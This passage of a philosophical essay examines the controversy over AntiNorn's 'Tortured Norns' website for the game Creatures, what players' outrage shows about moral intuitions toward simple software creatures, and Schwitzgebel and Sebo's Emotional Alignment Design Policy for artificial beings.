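The last case is much weaker. You can reasonably object to someone simulating your murder, but a dog has no idea that norns exist and no obvious interest in how people treat them. The argument also implies that it is wrong to kill zombies, aliens and even Nazi soldiers in a game about the Second World War. The philosopher accepts this and suggests that simulated killing seems innocent only because we grew up surrounded by it. If so, players may have been angrier at AntiNorn than at people who play shooters mainly because they were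 less used to what he did. Researchers could test this guess. It may also be that people are wrong to condemn the abuse of norns, rather than wrong to accept killing in shooters.

### Living with norns

In *Robot rights?* (2010), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argues that a thing's moral standing comes from its relations with people, including how they live with it and talk about it. He thinks we should not begin by asking what it has inside. His argument suits norns unusually well because players named them, registered their births, photographed them and wrote their epitaphs. A norn could therefore have some standing in a household that treated it as a pet.

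Kim describes a similar change among *Sims* players. On forums for the first game, players traded ways to kill their characters, such as deleting the ladders from a swimming pool. After *The Sims 2* added aging, genetics and memories, players wrote more often about the moral problem of killing. In a thread called "Please, don't kill them all", one player warned that a surviving character would remember the death and cry. Kim draws on selected posts, which illustrate a change in attitude but don't show how common it was.

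On Coeckelbergh's view, however, the same norn could have different moral standing in two places. A rescuer treated one copy of Slave as a patient, while AntiNorn treated another as a toy to beat. If each owner's relationship with a norn determines its standing, AntiNorn could escape any duty to Slave by refusing to care about her. Coeckelbergh could reply that the whole community shapes these relationships, but the *Creatures* community disagreed about norns. Communities have also denied standing to people they enslaved, and the obvious objection is that those people could suffer, whatever anyone thought of them.

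John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, gives less weight to relationships and more to behavior. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. We judge the minds of other people and animals by their behavior, so he thinks it would be unfair to demand more from a robot. On this view, we couldn't disregard a norn's behavior by assuming that it feels nothing. According to Kim, the philosopher Matthew Elton had made a similar argument about video games, finding no morally important difference between real animals and some animated characters.

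A norn probably does not behave enough like a dog to qualify. It cries out and learns from punishment, but it walks into walls and apparently cannot learn to fear a place where something hurt it. It may behave more like an insect, but people disagree about what we owe to insects, so the comparison does little to settle what we owe to norns.

The Confused Norns, which look shocked when a slap releases pleasant chemicals, raise another problem for Danaher. Their faces suggest that slaps hurt, while the actions they learn to repeat suggest that they enjoy being slapped. He could say that what a norn consistently does matters more than its facial expression. But then the yelps and sad faces that upset so many players would count for little.

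### Harm to other people

AntiNorn's site upset many players, who could certainly suffer, but distress alone doesn't make someone's play wrong. People can be upset by almost anything, and players who hated the site could avoid it. If distress were enough, Voskuil would have had to stop promoting wolfling runs as soon as anyone found them cruel.

AntiNorn wanted a reaction from people who loved norns, and he believed that most of those who threatened him were children. He told Frauenfelder it was "a bit sad to actually see kids so full of hate", yet he planned to keep adding norns and pictures. Probably the best reason to think he did something wrong is that he was willing to keep provoking people he thought were children, and that reason doesn't depend on what a norn can feel.

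Children who reached the site through the webring had even less choice, because they may have expected another page of cute norns. Eagle Woman's phrase "emotional child abuse" seems too strong for pictures of cartoon animals, but a young child who loved their own norn could well have found them upsetting. AntiNorn could have avoided much of this problem by adding a warning page or leaving the ring.

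He may also have wronged the people who adopted Slave and bred her without knowing about her inherited drinking problem. If he hid the defective gene, he spoiled other people's breeding projects, as someone might by giving away diseased plants. Experienced players knew that a norn from a torture site could have something wrong with it, but beginners may not have.

AntiNorn provoked people on purpose, but that did not give them a right to threaten him with torture. If norns feel nothing, he was the only one in the dispute whom anyone threatened with real pain. He expected the threats and mostly laughed at them, so they may have done him little harm, but the people who sent them could not have known that.

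### The case for AntiNorn

AntiNorn's simplest defense is that he tortured no one. He damaged his own copies of a program, on his own computer, and anyone who wanted a happy norn could still have one. The philosopher Morgan Luck pointed out that gamers defend virtual murder in the same way, and that this defense would equally justify virtual child molestation, which most people find unacceptable. Someone who uses it for AntiNorn has to accept both acts or explain why cruelty to a virtual animal is more like virtual murder than virtual child molestation.

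Mackie argues that by displaying abused norns, AntiNorn also "visibly fractures the aura" around their status as living things, so that players could examine an idea the game had encouraged them to take for granted. His site probably made people think about this more than another essay on artificial life would have.

Walt Williams, who wrote the war game *Spec Ops: The Line*, tried to provoke similar thoughts by having players commit atrocities. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* replies that people learn little by simulating acts they already know are immoral. That reply is less effective against AntiNorn, because players did not already know whether beating a norn was immoral. Still, AntiNorn could have raised the question with one tortured norn and an article, without recipes for Breaded Hatchling Norn.

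AntiNorn could also say that *Creatures* was an open-ended game and he had bought it like everyone else. *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* lists torture alongside other ways to play, such as breeding grendels, running experiments, or ignoring the norns and tinkering with the ecosystem. The players who worried about real violence agreed that he could play however he wanted. Having the right to do something does not make it kind or admirable, so they could respect his choice and still tell him it was cruel.

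AntiNorn's right to play did not entitle him to a place in the Worldwide Norn Association webring, which somebody else owned. The owner could have removed his site, Tortured Norns, from the ring, and he could still have slapped norns and published the pictures.

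## What do players' reactions show about intuitions toward simple software beings?

Players' anger at AntiNorn shows that people can care intensely about a simple software being. The anger is much weaker evidence that they thought norns could suffer. They may have pitied norns without believing that norns felt pain, as people pity characters in a film. They may also have been defending the way their community played the game, or reacting to a man who had set out to annoy them.

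One player could have had all of these reasons at once. But each of them would lead us to expect different behavior elsewhere:

| If players were mainly... | ...they should also have |
|---|---|
| Protecting beings they thought could suffer | Objected to torturing grendels, and to norn deaths that nobody saw |
| Feeling pity without that belief | Cared most about creatures that looked or sounded hurt, even while doubting that they felt anything |
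| Defending their community's customs | Objected to other ways of playing that had nothing to do with care |
| Answering a provocation | Ignored torture that nobody advertised |

### Norns and grendels

Grendels are the best test of these intuitions, because they have much the same brain and chemistry as norns. The blog post *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* says the species differ "only superficially". Anyone who believed a norn could suffer should have believed the same of a grendel.

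Many players nevertheless beat grendels cheerfully, and nobody is known to have started a petition or sent a death threat on a grendel's behalf. The developers encouraged these players, promising in the *Creatures 2* manual a chance to rid Albia of "the menace of the vicious Grendels forever". One commenter on SplurgyA's history fondly recalls that players of *Creatures 3* could build an anti-grendel sludge gun.

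Some players defended grendels. According to TV Tropes, fans often argued over whether grendels deserved the most sadistic deaths imaginable or were misunderstood victims. *Maybe the Grendel just needs a hug* (alex, 2015) defends grendels and describes players who tamed them or crossed them with norns. alex had also seen references to a Grendel Liberation Front but could not find it online.

A player who believed that norns feel pain could still justify hitting a grendel to protect them, just as a farmer who cares about animals might shoot a wolf to protect sheep. That would not justify killing it slowly. A player who thought grendels deserved a slow death would have to blame them. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) points out that it makes sense to be frustrated with a baby who spills juice on a rug, but not to resent the baby, who cannot yet reason about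 right and wrong. Grendels cannot reason about right and wrong either, so they are poor targets for blame.

alex did not pity the grendel because of anything in its brain. A machine had produced it, it lived alone, and it was probably hungry because nobody had taught it to find food. It made norns sick by following them around and snuggling them. alex eventually sent it a companion, a senile old norn so full of medicine that the grendel could no longer hurt him. Other players saw the same behavior as an attack.

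This looks more like pity than a belief about which creatures can suffer. But we can't tell from the comparison what turned most players against grendels, because their looks, behavior and story all made them less likable. A player in *Moments in gaming that made you think* remembers them as "horrible, scaly trollish creatures". Someone could separate these influences by making creatures with grendel genes look like norns and creatures with norn genes look like grendels, then asking new players to raise both.

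### Slaps, neglect and drowned Sims

According to the Creatures Wiki, some players would say that discipline and torture differ only in degree. AntiNorn may have been making this point in "A definition of Norn Torture?". The wiki does not quote the essay's real-life analogies, but the question mark in the title suggests he doubted that players could define torture in a way that condemned him but not them.

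If that was his argument, it works against a player who objected only to the number of slaps, but not against one who distinguished slapping to teach from slapping for fun. Players could make that distinction whether they believed norns felt pain or only pitied them, so ordinary slapping is weak evidence for either explanation over the other.

Most players' acceptance of wolfling runs is more informative. A norn's hunger gauge reads the same whether a person starved it or it never learned to eat, so people who believed that hunger hurt norns should have worried about these runs. But people who are sure that foxes suffer rarely feel obliged to feed every hungry fox. A simpler explanation for the players' calm is that pity depends on seeing the victim, and nobody was watching most of the deaths.

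Players of *The Sims* have killed characters who look far more human than norns and told the stories as jokes. The game scholar Jesper Juul collected some from Reddit in *Worst thing you've done in The Sims*. One player drowned a Sim and made everyone come to the funeral in swimwear. Another, wanting to fill a graveyard beside a church, shut families of eight in a burning building about nine times. A third befriended a married man, drowned him, married his widow and killed the rest of her family to get the house.

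The question encouraged boasting, so these stories do not show how most players treat their Sims, but they suggest that a human shape is not enough to make people protective. The players wanted something other than suffering, such as tombstones, a mansion or a good joke, while AntiNorn, who dedicated his site to people who loved torturing norns, treated the suffering itself as the goal.

Juul connects the stories to his work on games without a fixed goal. He argues that such games let players express themselves, so some players will express things that offend others. *Creatures* was also a game without a fixed goal. On this view, players may have objected to what Tortured Norns expressed, regardless of what they thought a norn could feel.

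### Customs and taunts

Mackie attributes the anger to the game's culture. The packaging described norns as small children and carried the line "their life is in your hands". Players learned that they were supposed to be caretakers, and AntiNorn reversed that role. Mackie draws on the cultural theorist Raymond Williams's idea that a dominant culture both produces and limits its own counterculture. AntiNorn's rebellion was limited in this sense, because he treated norns badly but still accepted that the game was about how people treat living things.

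This reading helps explain why players approved of beating grendels, since the *Creatures 3* box presented norns as frequent victims of grendel violence. It doesn't explain why players tolerated so many other departures from caretaking, such as breeding paralyzed norns or ignoring norns. If the community's rule was only that players must not be cruel for fun, the obvious explanation for the rule is pity for norns.

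AntiNorn was also trying to make people angry, and he kept taunting them after he had succeeded. According to the Creatures Wiki, his page for Slave called her "everyone's favorite little drunken Norn". Eating a norn is hardly kinder than slapping one, but players could be much more relaxed about it when everyone was joking and nobody was taunting them. TV Tropes describes a Usenet debate, set off by a misspelled post, between pretend norn-eaters and pretend animal activists. The debate led players to make "Norn Bread" for the game.

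*My Thoughts On Norn Torture*, a 2011 blog post defending the practice, says that some players still tortured norns but were "much less vocal" about it, and that the defenders of norn rights had mostly gone silent. The post's only comment is a polite request to update some links to the Creatures Wiki. Far fewer people were playing by then, so there were fewer left to be offended, but this quiet is still what we would expect if the earlier uproar depended heavily on provocation.

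Provocation cannot be the whole explanation, because taunts only upset people who already care. Nursing Slave back to health would also be an odd response to an insult. And nobody had provoked the commenter on SplurgyA's history who played *Creatures* at about six and "bawled" every time a norn died.

The best explanation for players' reactions is probably that they felt pity without a settled belief about the creatures. In *are they alive*, a newsgroup member called Thomas imagined an insect so badly crippled that it had no more senses than a norn. He asked whether it would still be alive and whether it would be justified to feel bad for it, the way people had felt bad about tortured norns. He took the feeling for granted but was unsure whether anything justified it. Similarly, Sharples felt responsible for a norn although he knew how the program worked, and Danielle Perren buried her Tamagotchi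 while admitting that it sounded stupid.

Some players surely believed that norns suffered, especially children who had read on the box that they were creating life. No survey of players from the time is known, so it is impossible to say how many believed this.

### How little does it take?

Sharples called norns "bipedal humanoid creatures", and they had fur, large eyes and a few words of English. Concern for them is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat software with no face or voice.

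A better example is Gridworld, an evolution simulator that a commenter on SplurgyA's history recommends. Its creatures have genomes and neural networks, as norns do. The first ones are generated at random, so some have no mouth and others cannot move. The commenter calls Gridworld "mostly just a desk toy" and would like to leave it running and look in every few days. In the replies, some people say they have bought it and others suggest similar programs, but nobody worries about the creatures without mouths.

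A Tamagotchi was cruder than a Gridworld creature in almost every way. It was a few pixels on a small screen and could not learn, yet some people buried theirs in coffins. The biggest difference is probably that a Tamagotchi depended on one particular person to answer its beeps, while a Gridworld creature needs nothing from anyone.

Cuteness helps people become attached to digital pets, but they can become attached without much of it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo note that we tend to give more moral concern to animals with large eyes, fur and symmetrical features. Norns had large eyes and fur, while grendels had scales. But people also became attached to Tamagotchis, which had room for only a very simple face.

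The effect of naming is harder to judge because a name usually comes with a story. In the Hexbug experiment, people hesitated about as long before hitting a toy with a history but no name as before hitting Frank, which had both. Slave's name may have mattered in a more practical way, by letting players talk about one victim instead of a collection of files.

Time spent with a creature explains players' grief better than it explains their outrage. In *The mad scientists at work*, Clark Elliott (1997) noticed the bond between *Creatures* users and the animals they raised from egg to old age, and asked how users would feel when a creature died, especially from neglect. Owners who grieved had often spent hours on the creature they lost. But the people who threatened AntiNorn had not raised his norns. Raising their own may have made them care about norns in general.

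AntiNorn's decision to publish may have contributed most to the outrage. He could have slapped norns at home for years without anyone knowing. Because he put up a website, strangers could see an abused norn, blame him for it, and rescue a copy.

People can care about a machine with very simple inner workings. Whether they do seems to depend more on its circumstances, such as having a life story or relying on a person.

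### Are the feelings evidence about the creature?

Many people felt that it was wrong to hurt norns, and their reaction may be some evidence that it was. We often treat a strong, widespread moral feeling as a reason to think an act is wrong, even before anyone can explain why.

A debunking argument tries to undermine such a feeling by showing that it has a cause unrelated to whether it is correct. For norns, it goes like this:

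1. People pity norns because of surface cues, such as large eyes, yelps and a story about helpless children.
2. A designer can add or remove these cues without changing whether the creature feels anything.
3. People would therefore pity norns just as much if norns felt nothing.
4. So their pity is not evidence that norns suffer.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third step matters. Suppose a dog yelps 90 percent of the times something hurts it and 5 percent of the times something merely startles it. A yelp is then 18 times as likely when the dog is hurt as when it is only startled, so it is good evidence of pain. A norn yelps when someone slaps it because its developers programmed it to. It would yelp just as often whether or not it felt the slap, so the yelp is no evidence either way about whether it feels anything.

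Defenders of the feeling can reply that we rely on the same cues with animals. Nobody can feel a dog's pain, and a person who ignored every yelp, limp and frightened look would treat dogs terribly. So it may seem unfair to dismiss these cues in norns.

But the cues work with dogs because a dog's yelp is usually connected to its pain, and they become less reliable when that connection is weak. People sometimes mistake a primate's bared teeth for a smile, as Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out, and find it cute when a flat-faced dog struggles to breathe. Breeders selected those dogs partly for their looks, much as the developers chose the norn's face. Our feelings about animals are a useful guide, but we have to correct them with what we know about each species, and we have to correct our feelings about norns with what we know about the program.

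The debunking argument removes one reason for thinking that norns felt something, but it does not show that they felt nothing, and it leaves the evidence from their design as it was. It also applies to indifference, since a player who felt nothing for a grendel was responding to scales and a bad reputation, which are no better as evidence than large eyes. Schwitzgebel and Garza warned in 2015 that our moral intuitions developed in a world without AI and might break down when applied to the "weird minds" that designers could create. Norns are a mild case because they at least look like animals.

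### Designing for the right feelings

If people respond to cues that designers control, designers could choose cues that lead people to the right response. Schwitzgebel and Garza briefly proposed this in 2015, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo developed it ten years later as the Emotional Alignment Design Policy. Under this policy, designers should create artificial beings that arouse feelings fitting the beings' real abilities and moral status.

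A being's design can lead people to care about it too much, which Schwitzgebel and Sebo call overshooting, or too little, which they call undershooting. It can also provoke the wrong kind of emotion, for example if the being screams in apparent agony when it is happy.

If norns felt nothing, players who thought AntiNorn was hurting them were attributing feelings that norns didn't have, and the developers had encouraged this. If the Confused Norns felt anything at all, their reversed expressions would mislead people in the third way. Whether or not norns had feelings, the contrast with grendels is a problem, because the developers gave the two species nearly the same kind of mind but encouraged players to cherish norns and exterminate grendels. Both attitudes can't be appropriate unless some small difference between the species matters a great deal.

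A company could try to correct overshooting by giving its creatures real feelings. Schwitzgebel and Sebo consider a future *Grand Theft Auto* whose characters seem to suffer when players stab them but feel nothing. They argue that it would be perverse to fix the mismatch by making the characters really suffer. Steve Grand should take this seriously in his work on Phantasia, because if he succeeds in giving his creatures feelings, a future AntiNorn could really torture them.

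*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the difficulty that designers can follow the policy only if they can judge a being's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that the design reflect any doubt about that standing. The more likely a being is to matter, the more features it could have that arouse empathy, such as a face and a voice. They also suggest mixing familiar features with strange ones, such as a face and voice with a shifting, shapeless form, to remind people that the being's interests may be unlike ours.

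The difficulty is less serious for norns than for more sophisticated software, because norns very probably felt nothing. If the game's designers had applied the policy strictly, they would have given norns plainer faces and no yelp. Fewer people might then have bought the game, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognize that companies can profit from making users more attached.

A warning label would not have been a full substitute. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI with an expressive face and a label that reads "I am not sentient". A user might believe the label and still feel that the AI is sentient. They think clear labeling might make it acceptable to sell such products to adults, but they suggest that governments should perhaps ban sales to children. A ban would have been excessive for *Creatures*, where the usual harm was that a player cried a little when a norn died.

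They also make an exception for fiction and role-play. It can be healthy to cry over a film or mourn a game character, provided that people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards. A player who wrote an epitaph for a norn and then went back to ordinary life did nothing the policy warns against. The player who emailed AntiNorn a threat of torture, however, directed feelings from the game at a real person.

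*Creatures* could therefore have kept its big-eyed norns, and even their tombstones, as long as players understood they were taking part in a fiction. The developers made this harder for players to understand by telling buyers that norns were alive and would feel pain.
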